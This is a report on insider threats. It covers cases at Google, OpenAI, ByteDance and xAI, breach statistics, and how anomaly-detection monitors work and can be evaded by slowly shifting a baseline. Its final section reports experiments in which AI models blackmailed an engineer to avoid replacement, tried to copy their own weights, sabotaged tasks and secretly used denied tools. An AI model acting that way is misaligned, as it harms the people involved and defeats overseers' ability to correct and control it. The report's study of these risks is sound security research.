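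Ding's timing only partly fits CERT's pattern. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. But he downloaded it from his personal account, and the transfers out of Google's network had ended about eight months before he left, so a review of his last 30 days on that network would have missed them.

*When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) points out that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools. Access controls therefore had little to block. McConnell, a lawyer at a firm that advises companies on such cases, credits Google with detecting unusual activity and reporting it.

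According to the 2024 indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his network history only after learning, at the end of the month, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then found a year of earlier uploads. Google already had the evidence of these, but it seems that nobody had a reason to look at it.

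A rule that staff must declare outside work might have given a reason to suspect Ding, but prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either of the two Chinese companies he was involved with, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. They also said he had an intern use his badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office. The disclosure rule and the badge record both depended on Ding's honesty, and the badge record would have misled anyone who checked it.

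The extent of the harm is unclear. Prosecutors argued that the documents would let Ding skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. His lawyers replied that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but wide access may make thefts from other companies harder to prosecute, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

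In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later.

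On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Both descriptions could be fair, since Ding kept copying files for a year but may have achieved little with them. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him.

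Access rules cannot record a user's purpose. In this case, even with search warrants, witnesses and an 11-day trial, prosecutors did not prove whom Ding intended to benefit.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The US Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, hid a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September 2026. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications.

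If the charge is true, Alfozan's conduct resembles what James Anderson called internal penetration, because he was allowed in the building but had no authority to use the room. His job may also have helped him prepare. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that he allegedly asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, identifies the tool as OpenAI's own Codex. Prosecutors say he also used it to look for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials.

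An engineer could have innocent reasons for asking each of those questions. But if an assistant will answer them for any employee, a spy can avoid much of the asking around that might draw attention. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described a similar problem with coding assistants that can read material from other teams' projects.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*, only executives and their assistants could book the room, and it had no camera in late September. The booking rule seems to have been the room's main protection, and it would not have stopped anyone from entering when the room was empty. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times that month, but there is no public sign that anyone questioned him before the device turned up. Antena 3 reports that staff found it during a routine check. OpenAI then traced the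 device using its AI models and put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television where the recorder had been.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken "model weights, source code, or customer data". That list doesn't include conversations, which were the alleged target. The Justice Department says meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and the company's work with governments.

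OpenAI recovered no files from the device, but in November prosecutors reported finding hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and prosecutors said many involved possible trade secrets. They also said he appeared to have uploaded some recordings to an online storage service. OpenAI thinks someone installed the device around 28 September. If the dates on the files are right, somebody had been recording at OpenAI for weeks before the company noticed.

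The engineer's motive is disputed. Prosecutors have left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They cite his frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government, including a member of the royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and say he has no covert ties to that government and did not steal secrets for it.

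In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The statements do not quite contradict each other, because having the material does not prove that he stole it for anyone, but the case was still unsettled.

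On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date. According to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026), the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to seek a delay.

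Anthropic's 2025 standard left out insiders recruited by a state, which assumes that such insiders can be identified. Two months after the discovery at OpenAI, neither the company nor the FBI had publicly established whether Alfozan was working for anyone.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and changes to Grok

Two other cases involve no theft. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The intern worked on advertising technology, and the company's account implies that he had enough access to a shared computing cluster to disrupt other people's training jobs.

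ByteDance did not publish a technical account of the failure. It seems that either nobody had to approve changes that could affect a colleague's training job, or the intern found a way around the approval. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how the team allocated computing resources, which would match the grievances in the Secret Service's sabotage cases. He reportedly denied responsibility.

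Posts online claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to the state-owned newspaper *Legal Weekly*. Sabotage of training is hard to recognize because ordinary bugs often make training runs fail or models learn poorly. Colleagues may spend weeks looking for an error before they suspect a person.

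The public could see the damage at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, within hours. The company's chatbot, Grok, receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, along with each user's message. In February 2025 users found that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, believing it would help. xAI removed it.

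Three months later, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 one morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. That person had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

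The review process was a two-person rule, and an insider apparently got past it when few colleagues were awake. A prompt is unusually easy to sabotage. Ding spent a year copying files, but an employee can change a prompt in minutes and affect every conversation that follows.

xAI did not publicly identify the person or explain the motive for the May change. The account is the company's own, and a company would usually rather blame an unauthorised employee than its own approved decisions. Approval is also no guarantee of safety. In July 2025 xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by Grok and traced them to an update of its own software, which it did not describe as unauthorised.

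### The AI-company cases compared

| Case | Access from the job | Control missing or bypassed | Harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google (convicted, appealing) | Confidential files on AI chips and data centres | Nobody reviewed a year of uploads; he hid his outside work | Loss of trade secrets; commercial use disputed | To build his own business, according to prosecutors; no proof that he meant to help the Chinese government |
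| Alfozan at OpenAI (alleged, denied) | Entry to the building; a tool that answered questions about rooms and meetings | A booking rule but no camera | Recordings of confidential meetings, according to prosecutors | Disputed |
| Intern at ByteDance (company's account, reportedly denied) | A shared training cluster | Apparently no effective check on changes that affected other people's jobs | Disrupted research; cost disputed | A reported grievance over resources |
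| Employees at xAI (company's account) | Enough access to change Grok's prompt | No approval in February; circumvented review in May | Slanted or irrelevant answers to the public | To help, in February; unknown in May |

As far as anyone has said, the suspected insider in every case was still working for the company. Removing access promptly would have hindered many of the earlier saboteurs, but it would have made little difference here. The technical demands also seem modest. The Los Angeles Times reports that the main component of the recorder, which OpenAI called sophisticated, sells for $24.

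Suppose an AI company's threat model covers only the theft of weights by outsiders. None of the four cases would appear in it. The company could widen the model one step at a time:

1. If it adds insiders but still considers only theft of weights, it still includes none of the four.
2. If it adds other secrets, it includes Ding's files and the alleged recordings at OpenAI.
3. If it adds sabotage of training, it includes the ByteDance intern.
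4. If it adds unauthorised changes to a product's behaviour, it includes the xAI employees.

In these cases, a narrow view of what needs protection would have been just as damaging as too much attention to outsiders, the more common criticism of threat models. A company that focused only on guarding weights from its own staff would have been no better prepared for a hidden recorder or an altered prompt. California's SB 53 is similarly narrow. Its provision on internal parties concerns transfers and modifications of unreleased weights, so it might cover sabotage of training but not the other three cases.

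An insider has also leaked model weights. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without the company's permission. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. The employee did not work for Mistral but had authorised access to the weights, which makes this a third-party insider case in CISA's scheme. A threat model limited to break-ins would also have missed it.

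### Hindsight and missing cases

The AI cases are too few to show which kind of insider harm is most common, and they became public for unusual reasons. Prosecutors brought charges in two of them. Grok's users could see its strange answers. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made a public statement only in October, after claims about the case had spread online. Without those claims, the case might have remained a personnel matter, as others presumably have. A company that discovers a theft of weights has even stronger reasons to keep quiet, because the news could alarm its investors, and other buyers could learn from it that a copy exists.

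It is also easy to name the failed control once the story is known. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who had been told that one outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not been told the outcome. People who read about OpenAI's conference room now will probably find the lack of a camera more obviously negligent than it seemed in August. The company has many other rooms, and a camera in a room for confidential meetings creates recordings that somebody could steal.

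For that reason, the cases are better evidence that a kind of harm can happen than that a company was careless. They also leave out the controls that worked. If an engineer asks to export a model and gives up when a colleague refuses, the case will never reach court, and the colleague may not know that she prevented a theft.

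## How common insider incidents are, and how well monitoring finds them

Case files show how particular insiders did harm, but not how often insiders do harm compared with outsiders. Security teams usually estimate that from annual counts of breaches, but the results depend heavily on definitions. In one large collection, the insider share of breaches is about 1%, 12% or 23%, depending on whether careless staff and stolen accounts are included.

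### Three recent counts

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the largest of the recent counts. Verizon, an American telecommunications company that also investigates breaches for paying clients, collects records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. The report covers 22,625 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, counting only cases in which data definitely reached somebody unauthorised. Outsiders were involved in 88% of them and insiders in 12%, down from 18% the year before.

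Verizon counts employees, contractors and interns as insiders, puts suppliers in a separate category, and counts former employees as outsiders. The treatment of former employees matters for sabotage, since most of the saboteurs in the Secret Service study had already left.

The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) reports 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. It attributes 53% to negligent staff, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to outsiders using stolen credentials. The study included only organisations that had suffered at least one serious insider event, so it cannot show how common insider incidents are, either among companies in general or relative to outside attacks.

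DTEX, which sells software for monitoring insiders, sponsored the study. Its figures are also not quite consistent. The totals of 7,490 incidents and 354 organisations give about 21 incidents per organisation, but the averages for the three categories add up to 25.4. An earlier edition, Ponemon Institute (2022), warned that the sample was not scientific, that margins of error could not be calculated, and that interviewers had estimated annual costs from four weeks of activity.

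The security company Exabeam surveyed 1,010 cybersecurity professionals, and 64% considered insiders, "whether malicious or compromised", a greater risk than outsiders (Exabeam, 2025). Exabeam sells tools that look for unusual behaviour by users.

| | Verizon | Ponemon Institute | Exabeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 22,625 breaches | 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, all with an insider event | 1,010 professionals |
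| Who counts as an insider | Current staff and contractors, including those who make mistakes | Staff, contractors and outsiders with stolen credentials | Malicious or compromised insiders |
| Result | Insiders in 12% of breaches | 53% negligent, 27% malicious, 20% stolen credentials | 64% fear insiders more |
| Who paid | Verizon | DTEX | Exabeam |

A different Exabeam survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. *AI Is Helping Security Teams* reports that 40% of respondents named external actors as a threat, the most common answer, and only 9% named malicious insiders. This survey listed compromised insiders separately, whereas the 2025 survey had combined them with malicious ones. This survey's respondents were also different. SecurityBrief UK reports that they had engaged with Exabeam at a London trade fair and were mostly from the UK and Ireland.

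### How the definition changes the answer

Verizon publishes enough detail to count the breaches it reports under other definitions. Honest mistakes, such as emailing a file to the wrong person, account for 1,750 of them, and deliberate misuse of access accounts for 766.

Convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches. Verizon gives the example of an employee who sends company data to a private email account to work from home. Money was the motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. Excluding convenience leaves roughly 40% of the 766 breaches, or about 300.

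A broader definition of an insider incident would raise the count. Attackers got in with stolen or abused credentials in 13% of the breaches that involved neither error nor misuse, or about 2,600 cases. Verizon classifies these attackers as outsiders, but Ponemon would count the cases as insider incidents.

| What counts as an insider breach | Breaches, approximately | Share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
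| Deliberate misuse, except for convenience | 300 | 1.4% |
| All deliberate misuse | 766 | 3.4% |
| Misuse and honest mistakes | 2,500 | 11% |
| Misuse, mistakes and break-ins through credentials | 5,100 | 23% |

The first row is the least certain because Verizon excludes breaches with unknown motives from its percentages. The third row is slightly below the official 12% because a few insider breaches belong to neither group. Verizon also reports that a person's unintentional act, such as falling for a fraudulent email, contributed to 62% of breaches. Though the number is accurate, a salesperson could mislead people by presenting it as the share of breaches "involving insiders."

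Carelessness is so common that its share of recorded insider incidents depends partly on how closely anyone looks for it. In data from software that monitors for confidential files leaving a company, the use of unapproved AI services was the third most common non-malicious insider action, with four times its share a year earlier. Employees submitted source code more often than any other type of data. A company that counts every such upload as an incident will conclude that its problem is negligence, while one that counts only confirmed losses may find hardly any incidents.

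*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) advises companies to prioritize careless staff because they cause most incidents. The study puts the average cost of a negligent incident at $747,107 and of a malicious one at $742,125, so by its figures, which type costs more in total depends mostly on how often each occurs. But averages are a poor guide to rare, severe losses, such as the theft of an AI company's best model, which might harm the company more than a hundred misdirected emails.

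### What the counts show about outsiders

Outsiders cause most detected and reported breaches. Of the three sources, only Verizon's compares outsiders with insiders, and the margin is wide. This supports spending a large part of a general security budget on defending against outsiders.

The main reason to doubt Verizon's figures is that some breaches are easier to detect than others. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was present in 48% of the breaches. Criminals who use it reveal themselves to their victims, unlike an engineer who copies a file she is allowed to read. Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported or unnoticed, and that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many records of it are available.

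This bias would have to be large for malicious insiders to be involved in as many breaches as outsiders. Outsiders took part in 88% of the recorded breaches, while deliberate misuse for reasons other than convenience made up about 1.4%. For the true numbers to be equal, an outside breach would have to be about 63 times as likely to enter the data as a breach of that kind, or about 26 times as likely if all deliberate misuse counts. Neither figure is impossible, but anyone who claims that malicious insiders outnumber outsiders should have evidence of a gap that large. James Anderson remarked in 1980 that internal penetration was often the more frequent kind, but that was before most companies were on the internet.

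Averages across industries may also mislead an AI developer. Insiders took part in 22% of breaches in education and 19% in health care, but 11% in the information sector and 3% in professional and technical services. Verizon cautions that reporting rules differ between industries, so part of this variation may reflect what organisations have to disclose. The share of breaches due to misuse also fell from 8% to 3% in two years, and Verizon attributes some of that fall to changes in who contributed data.

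None of these percentages is a probability of attack. If 12% of recorded breaches involve insiders, that doesn't mean a company has a 12% chance of an insider breach, or that 12% of its staff are dangerous. The collection also counts all breaches equally, regardless of how much was lost. A developer deciding how to protect model weights would want to know who is likely to steal them, but there are far too few public cases to calculate that.

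### How anomaly detection works

Access rules cannot record purpose, so many companies try to infer it from behaviour. Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for each person and raises an alert when they depart from it.

The software first turns raw logs into numbers, called features, for each person and day. They might include the number of logins after 8 p.m., files copied to a USB drive, megabytes sent outside and machines used. It then calculates each person's usual level and how much that level varies. The simplest score is

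*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *x* is today's value, *μ* is the person's average and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation. An engineer who copies 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, scores 5 on a day when she copies 90. If the company has set the threshold at 4, an analyst gets an alert.

Looking at one feature at a time misses odd combinations. Working late may be normal for her and so may using a USB drive, but she may never have done both on the same evening. A common way to combine features is the Mahalanobis distance, given by

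*D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**).

Here **x** is the list of today's values, **μ** is the list of usual values, and **Σ** records how the features vary together. A day scores highly if its combination of values is unusual for that person, even if each value alone is not.

More elaborate systems replace the formula with a machine-learning model. An autoencoder, for instance, is a neural network that compresses each day's data and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar days well and unusual ones badly, so its error serves as the score. Other models learn the usual order of actions and give high scores to improbable sequences. Many products also compare each person with colleagues in similar jobs, so that unusual activity around a tax deadline does not make the whole accounts department look suspicious.

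All of these methods detect rare behavior, but harmful behavior isn't always rare. The engineer who keeps one of her routine Tuesday copies of the weights would get an anomaly score close to zero. A patient thief can also shift the baseline. If she increases her copying by 5% a week, she will be copying more than twelve times as much after a year, though no week will look very different from the one before. Fixed limits on total volume would catch her, but software that constantly updates its baseline might not.

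Some insiders are fraudulent from the day they are hired, so monitoring software has no record of innocent behavior to compare them with. Verizon describes North Korean IT workers who use stolen identities to get remote jobs abroad, with local accomplices hosting their laptops. It estimates that they have used about 15,000 identities, typically three to five per worker, which suggests several thousand workers. Some employers discovered that these workers were among their best new recruits. Most seem to want the salary and work diligently for it, so a detector that compared one of them with his own past behavior would find no change. Checking identities during hiring is more likely to stop them.

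### Tests of the detectors

Researchers need records of real insiders to test detectors, but companies rarely share them. Most published work therefore uses artificial data from CERT. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how this data was generated. A program simulates the logins, emails, web visits, file copies and USB use of an imaginary company's staff over about a year and a half. Glasser and Lindauer then add simulated insiders who follow written scenarios. In one, an employee who has never worked late or used a USB drive begins to do both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company.

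The versions of the dataset differ greatly in how many insiders are malicious. Release 4.2 has 1,000 staff, of whom 70 are malicious. Release 6.2 has 4,000 staff and only five malicious insiders, who produce 470 of about 135 million recorded events.

Results on this data are often impressive. In *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning*, Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2020) trained models on a limited number of labelled examples. At best, the models detected 85% of the malicious insiders while wrongly flagging 0.78% of the other users. These results deserve more weight than many because they are reported per person and come from tests on users the models had not seen in training.

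Newer detectors use language models. In *Confront Insider Threat* (2025), Song, Zhang and Gao translate each user's logged actions into ordinary sentences, so that the model can use details that a table of counts discards. They train the model first on general patterns of behaviour and then on the habits of particular users. The second stage is meant to separate real threats from unusual but harmless behaviour. On release 6.2, its F1 score was 0.894. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found), so this score could mean about 89% on each.

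That would be excellent in a real company, but release 6.2 contains only five malicious people, all of them invented. Scoring more events doesn't add more cases, so a detector that works on these five may fail on others.

Yu, Xie and colleagues tested this problem more directly in *Chimera* (2025). They had language-model agents play the employees of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, with meetings and schedules, and included 15 types of insider attack. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on the new data, compared with 0.99 on CERT's. Scores might fall further on data from a real company, but *Chimera* is also a simulation and does not show by how much.

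Synthetic data can make a detector look better than it is. Simulated staff tend to behave more regularly than real staff, who change teams, cover for sick colleagues and work all night before a deadline. The malicious scenarios also contain clues that their designers chose to include. Some researchers split the data at random, so different days from the same insider appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can learn to recognise that person. CERT's releases also contain a larger share of malicious insiders than most employers would expect to have.

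ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales), a research programme that the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2010, avoided the first of these weaknesses. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes one of its projects, which used monitoring records from about 5,500 real employees, who produced some 5.5 million actions a day. A separate "red team" invented malicious insiders and inserted their activity into the records without telling the detection team what to look for. The detectors used more than 100 features and several kinds of algorithm.

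Over two months of data, the best area under the curve was 0.979. This is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious user-day (one person's activity on one day) scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An ordinary user-day therefore outranks a malicious one 2.1% of the time. On a day when 5,500 people work, on average about 115 ordinary user-days score higher than a malicious one.

The top of the ranking was better than this average suggests. Among the 50 highest-scoring user-days, malicious ones were up to 65 times as common as in the data as a whole. The number an analyst would find depends on how rare they are overall. At 65 times the overall rate, about three of the top 50 would be malicious if one user-day in 1,000 were. If only one in 100,000 were malicious, an analyst would usually read all 50 and find none.

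ADAMS provides better evidence than CERT's data because the background behaviour was real. But the attacks were invented, and the results may not hold for an insider who knows what the software measures.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if few people are doing harm. Suppose a hypothetical company has 10,000 staff, five of whom are doing harm. Its software detects 90% of harmful insiders, which is a generous assumption, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag four or five harmful insiders and about 100 people who are doing no harm.

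The software flags 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 of the harmful insiders on average. It also flags 0.01 × 9,995, or about 100, of the innocent ones. The share of alerts that are right is

4.5 / (4.5 + 100) ≈ 4%.

If the company reduces its false alarm rate to 0.1%, it gets only about ten false alarms, and the share of alerts that are right rises to 4.5 / 14.5, or about 31%. About two out of three alerts would still point to an innocent person. With the 85% detection rate and 0.78% false alarm rate that Le and colleagues achieved, about 5% of alerts would be right.

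The same arithmetic explains much of the difference between laboratory results and practice:

| Population | Doing harm | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT release 4.2 | 70 of 1,000 | 1% | 63 | 9 | 87% |
| CERT release 6.2 | 5 of 4,000 | 1% | 4.5 | 40 | 10% |
| Hypothetical company | 5 of 10,000 | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Hypothetical company | 5 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

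The first three rows describe the same detector and differ only in the base rate (the share of people doing harm). Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He calculated that a useful system might need fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 events, a rate he thought might be unattainable.

If the company runs the check every week and false alarms occur at random, it gets about 5,200 false alarms a year, and each innocent employee has a 41% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the alarms probably cluster on people with irregular jobs, such as administrators who repair servers at night. Analysts may learn to ignore alarms about these people, who often have the most access.

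The detector is still useful for deciding where to look, though it would be a mistake to treat an alert as evidence of guilt. Checking the 104 people it flagged would find 4.5 harmful insiders on average, compared with about 0.05 if 104 people were checked at random.

A second check can considerably raise the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose an analyst reviews every alert, keeps 90% of the true ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the false ones. About four true and five false alerts remain, so 45% are correct. This assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's. Both may wrongly flag the engineer if her behaviour looks strange because she has just changed teams.

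Companies can also search where insider incidents are more common. For example, CERT advises them to examine a departing employee's recent activity. Verizon recommends a similar review for staff with access to the most sensitive data, and says such reviews have caught numerous breaches in its dataset. The review still has to go back far enough, since Linwei Ding had finished his transfers out of Google's network about eight months before he left.

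### Harm to trust and privacy

The company in the example monitors 9,995 people who have done nothing wrong, whether or not it finds the five. Monitoring can affect how they work. Ravid and colleagues (2022) reviewed electronic performance monitoring across 94 samples, with more than 23,000 workers, and found no evidence that it improved performance and a small increase in stress. Security monitoring has a different purpose, but the difference may matter little to an employee whose screen is being recorded.

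Monitoring might even encourage some of the misconduct it is meant to prevent. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel and colleagues reported that monitored employees broke more workplace rules. In their experiment, participants who were told they were under surveillance cheated more on a task. They proposed that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own behaviour. The effect was weaker among people who thought they were treated fairly. The misconduct in these studies was mostly minor, so they provide little evidence about espionage. They do suggest that a company should consider the resentment monitoring may cause, especially since revenge was the usual motive for sabotage in the Secret Service study.

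The records are also sensitive. Verizon cites research on almost 270,000 work computers, which found that about one employee in 500 had opened compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content, on a work device. Verizon suggests that these people may be easier to blackmail. A company of 10,000 would have about 20 of them. Even if a list of those 20 included all five harmful insiders, which is unlikely, the other 15 people on it would not be harmful insiders. The list would also be useful to a blackmailer, and the analysts who can read it are insiders too.

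European law limits such monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a man whose employer had dismissed him after reading his private messages on a work account, and held that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts to ask whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer that records every keystroke because one employee in 2,000 might be a thief could have trouble showing that a less intrusive method would not have worked.

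### The danger to whistleblowers

Monitoring software can fail to distinguish a whistleblower from a thief because it cannot observe their purpose. Both may open documents outside their normal work, copy them and contact somebody outside the organisation.

In 2012 the New York Times reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had monitored the computers of a group of its own scientists who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The monitoring software took images of their screens, recorded their keystrokes, and captured messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The agency said it was looking for leaks of companies' confidential information. That may have been its aim, but it also collected the scientists' complaints about the agency.

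The US government has tried to protect whistleblowers from insider-threat monitoring. Under the 2011 executive order that created the National Insider Threat Task Force, the order's programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. In 2012 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, urged agencies to ensure their monitoring did not interfere with confidential disclosures.

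Such a promise is hard to build into software. An analyst may have to read a message to learn that the law protects it, and by then the whistleblower has lost her anonymity. A stronger safeguard is never to collect some communications, such as those with inspectors general, regulators and an employee's lawyer. A thief could try to send stolen data through these channels, but the recipients are unlikely to be buyers.

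Companies can also restrict the monitoring team with the two-person rule and an audit log. Analysts might see a code number instead of a name until a second person, from the legal or privacy department, agrees that the alert justifies identifying someone. A log of the analysts' searches would show whether a manager had asked them to look up a critic. These controls work only if the second person can refuse a request from a senior executive.

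The conflict is especially sharp for AI developers because the public may depend on their employees to learn about a dangerous model. An engineer who copies evaluation results to show a regulator that her company has hidden a risk will probably trigger the same alert as one who copies them for a rival. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report certain dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But this protection covers the report, and the security team may see an alert about the copying before anyone receives the report.

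### Detecting people and limiting access

A limit on what an account can do works equally well whether insider theft is common or rare. If nobody can send more than a gigabyte a month out of the cluster, the limit stops a thief without anyone having to decide who looks suspicious, and no innocent person is accused. It is just as effective against outsiders with stolen passwords, who are more common than malicious employees, according to Verizon's figures.

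Limits also block honest work, much as monitoring raises false alarms. Suppose 200 engineers each need a large export four times a year, and each approval takes half an hour of a colleague's time. Approvals would take 400 hours a year, nearly all for honest requests. But the engineers know the rule in advance, and having to get approval is less humiliating than being investigated.

Limits on access are also difficult to maintain. Verizon examined weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems and found that it took almost eight months to fix half of the problems. It says that choosing the right permissions in a modern cloud system is almost impossible in the time staff normally have. In a separate set of assessments, 16% of organisations had systems so loosely configured that an attacker with an ordinary account, which an insider has from the first day of work, had at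 least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator's account or system.

There is little direct evidence on which approach saves more. Ponemon Institute estimates that privileged access management, which restricts and supervises powerful accounts, saves an average of $6.1 million, and that behaviour analytics saves $5.1 million. The study's sponsor sells monitoring, so it had some reason to prefer the opposite order. But the companies that buy these tools probably differ from those that don't, and the gap is small for a study with no margins of error.

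Restricting access and monitoring work better together than either does alone, because fewer people with access means fewer false alerts to investigate. If all 10,000 staff could reach the weights, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alerts each time it checked them. If only 50 could, it would produce about one every two checks, and somebody could investigate each one properly. The company could also leave the other 9,950 largely unmonitored as far as the weights are concerned.

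It therefore makes sense for a company that has done neither to limit access first, then monitor the people who still have it. Monitoring is most necessary for people the limits don't stop, such as administrators who can change the rules or the few engineers allowed to copy the weights. It also has to be quick. The organisations Ponemon studied took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and a thief can copy a model in far less time.

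## Experiments and incidents in which an AI system misused its access

The court cases and breach statistics concern people. Evidence about AI systems is newer. Researchers have put AI models into fictional workplaces to see whether they would misuse their access, and in 2026 AI agents broke into several real organisations while developers were testing the agents.

### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls "agentic misalignment", in which researchers placed AI models in simulated companies and put them under pressure. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that, with enough pressure, leading models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running.

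The best-known scenario had already appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on risks and abilities that Anthropic released with the model. Researchers gave the model access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that the June study covered 16 models and that Anthropic stressed the problem was not unique to its own models.

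Somebody had given the model access to the emails it used for blackmail, so it didn't need a stolen password or a software flaw. James Anderson called this kind of misuse misfeasance in 1980. Least privilege, which means giving a model only the access its job requires, would help in some jobs, such as answering customers' questions, where the model doesn't need to see messages about an engineer's private life. But a model that manages the engineer's whole mailbox can't avoid seeing them.

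In other experiments listed by Pistillo and colleagues, models covertly reported information to outsiders, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights, or secretly used a tool they had been denied.

There are three main objections to treating such results as evidence about real workplaces. The first is that the scenes are contrived, since few real inboxes contain both a threat to replace the model and a damaging secret about the person making the threat. The second is that a scene may let the model choose only between failing and causing harm, so the results reveal little about how a model would act if it could ask somebody for help. The third is that the model may recognise a test and do what the story seems to call for.

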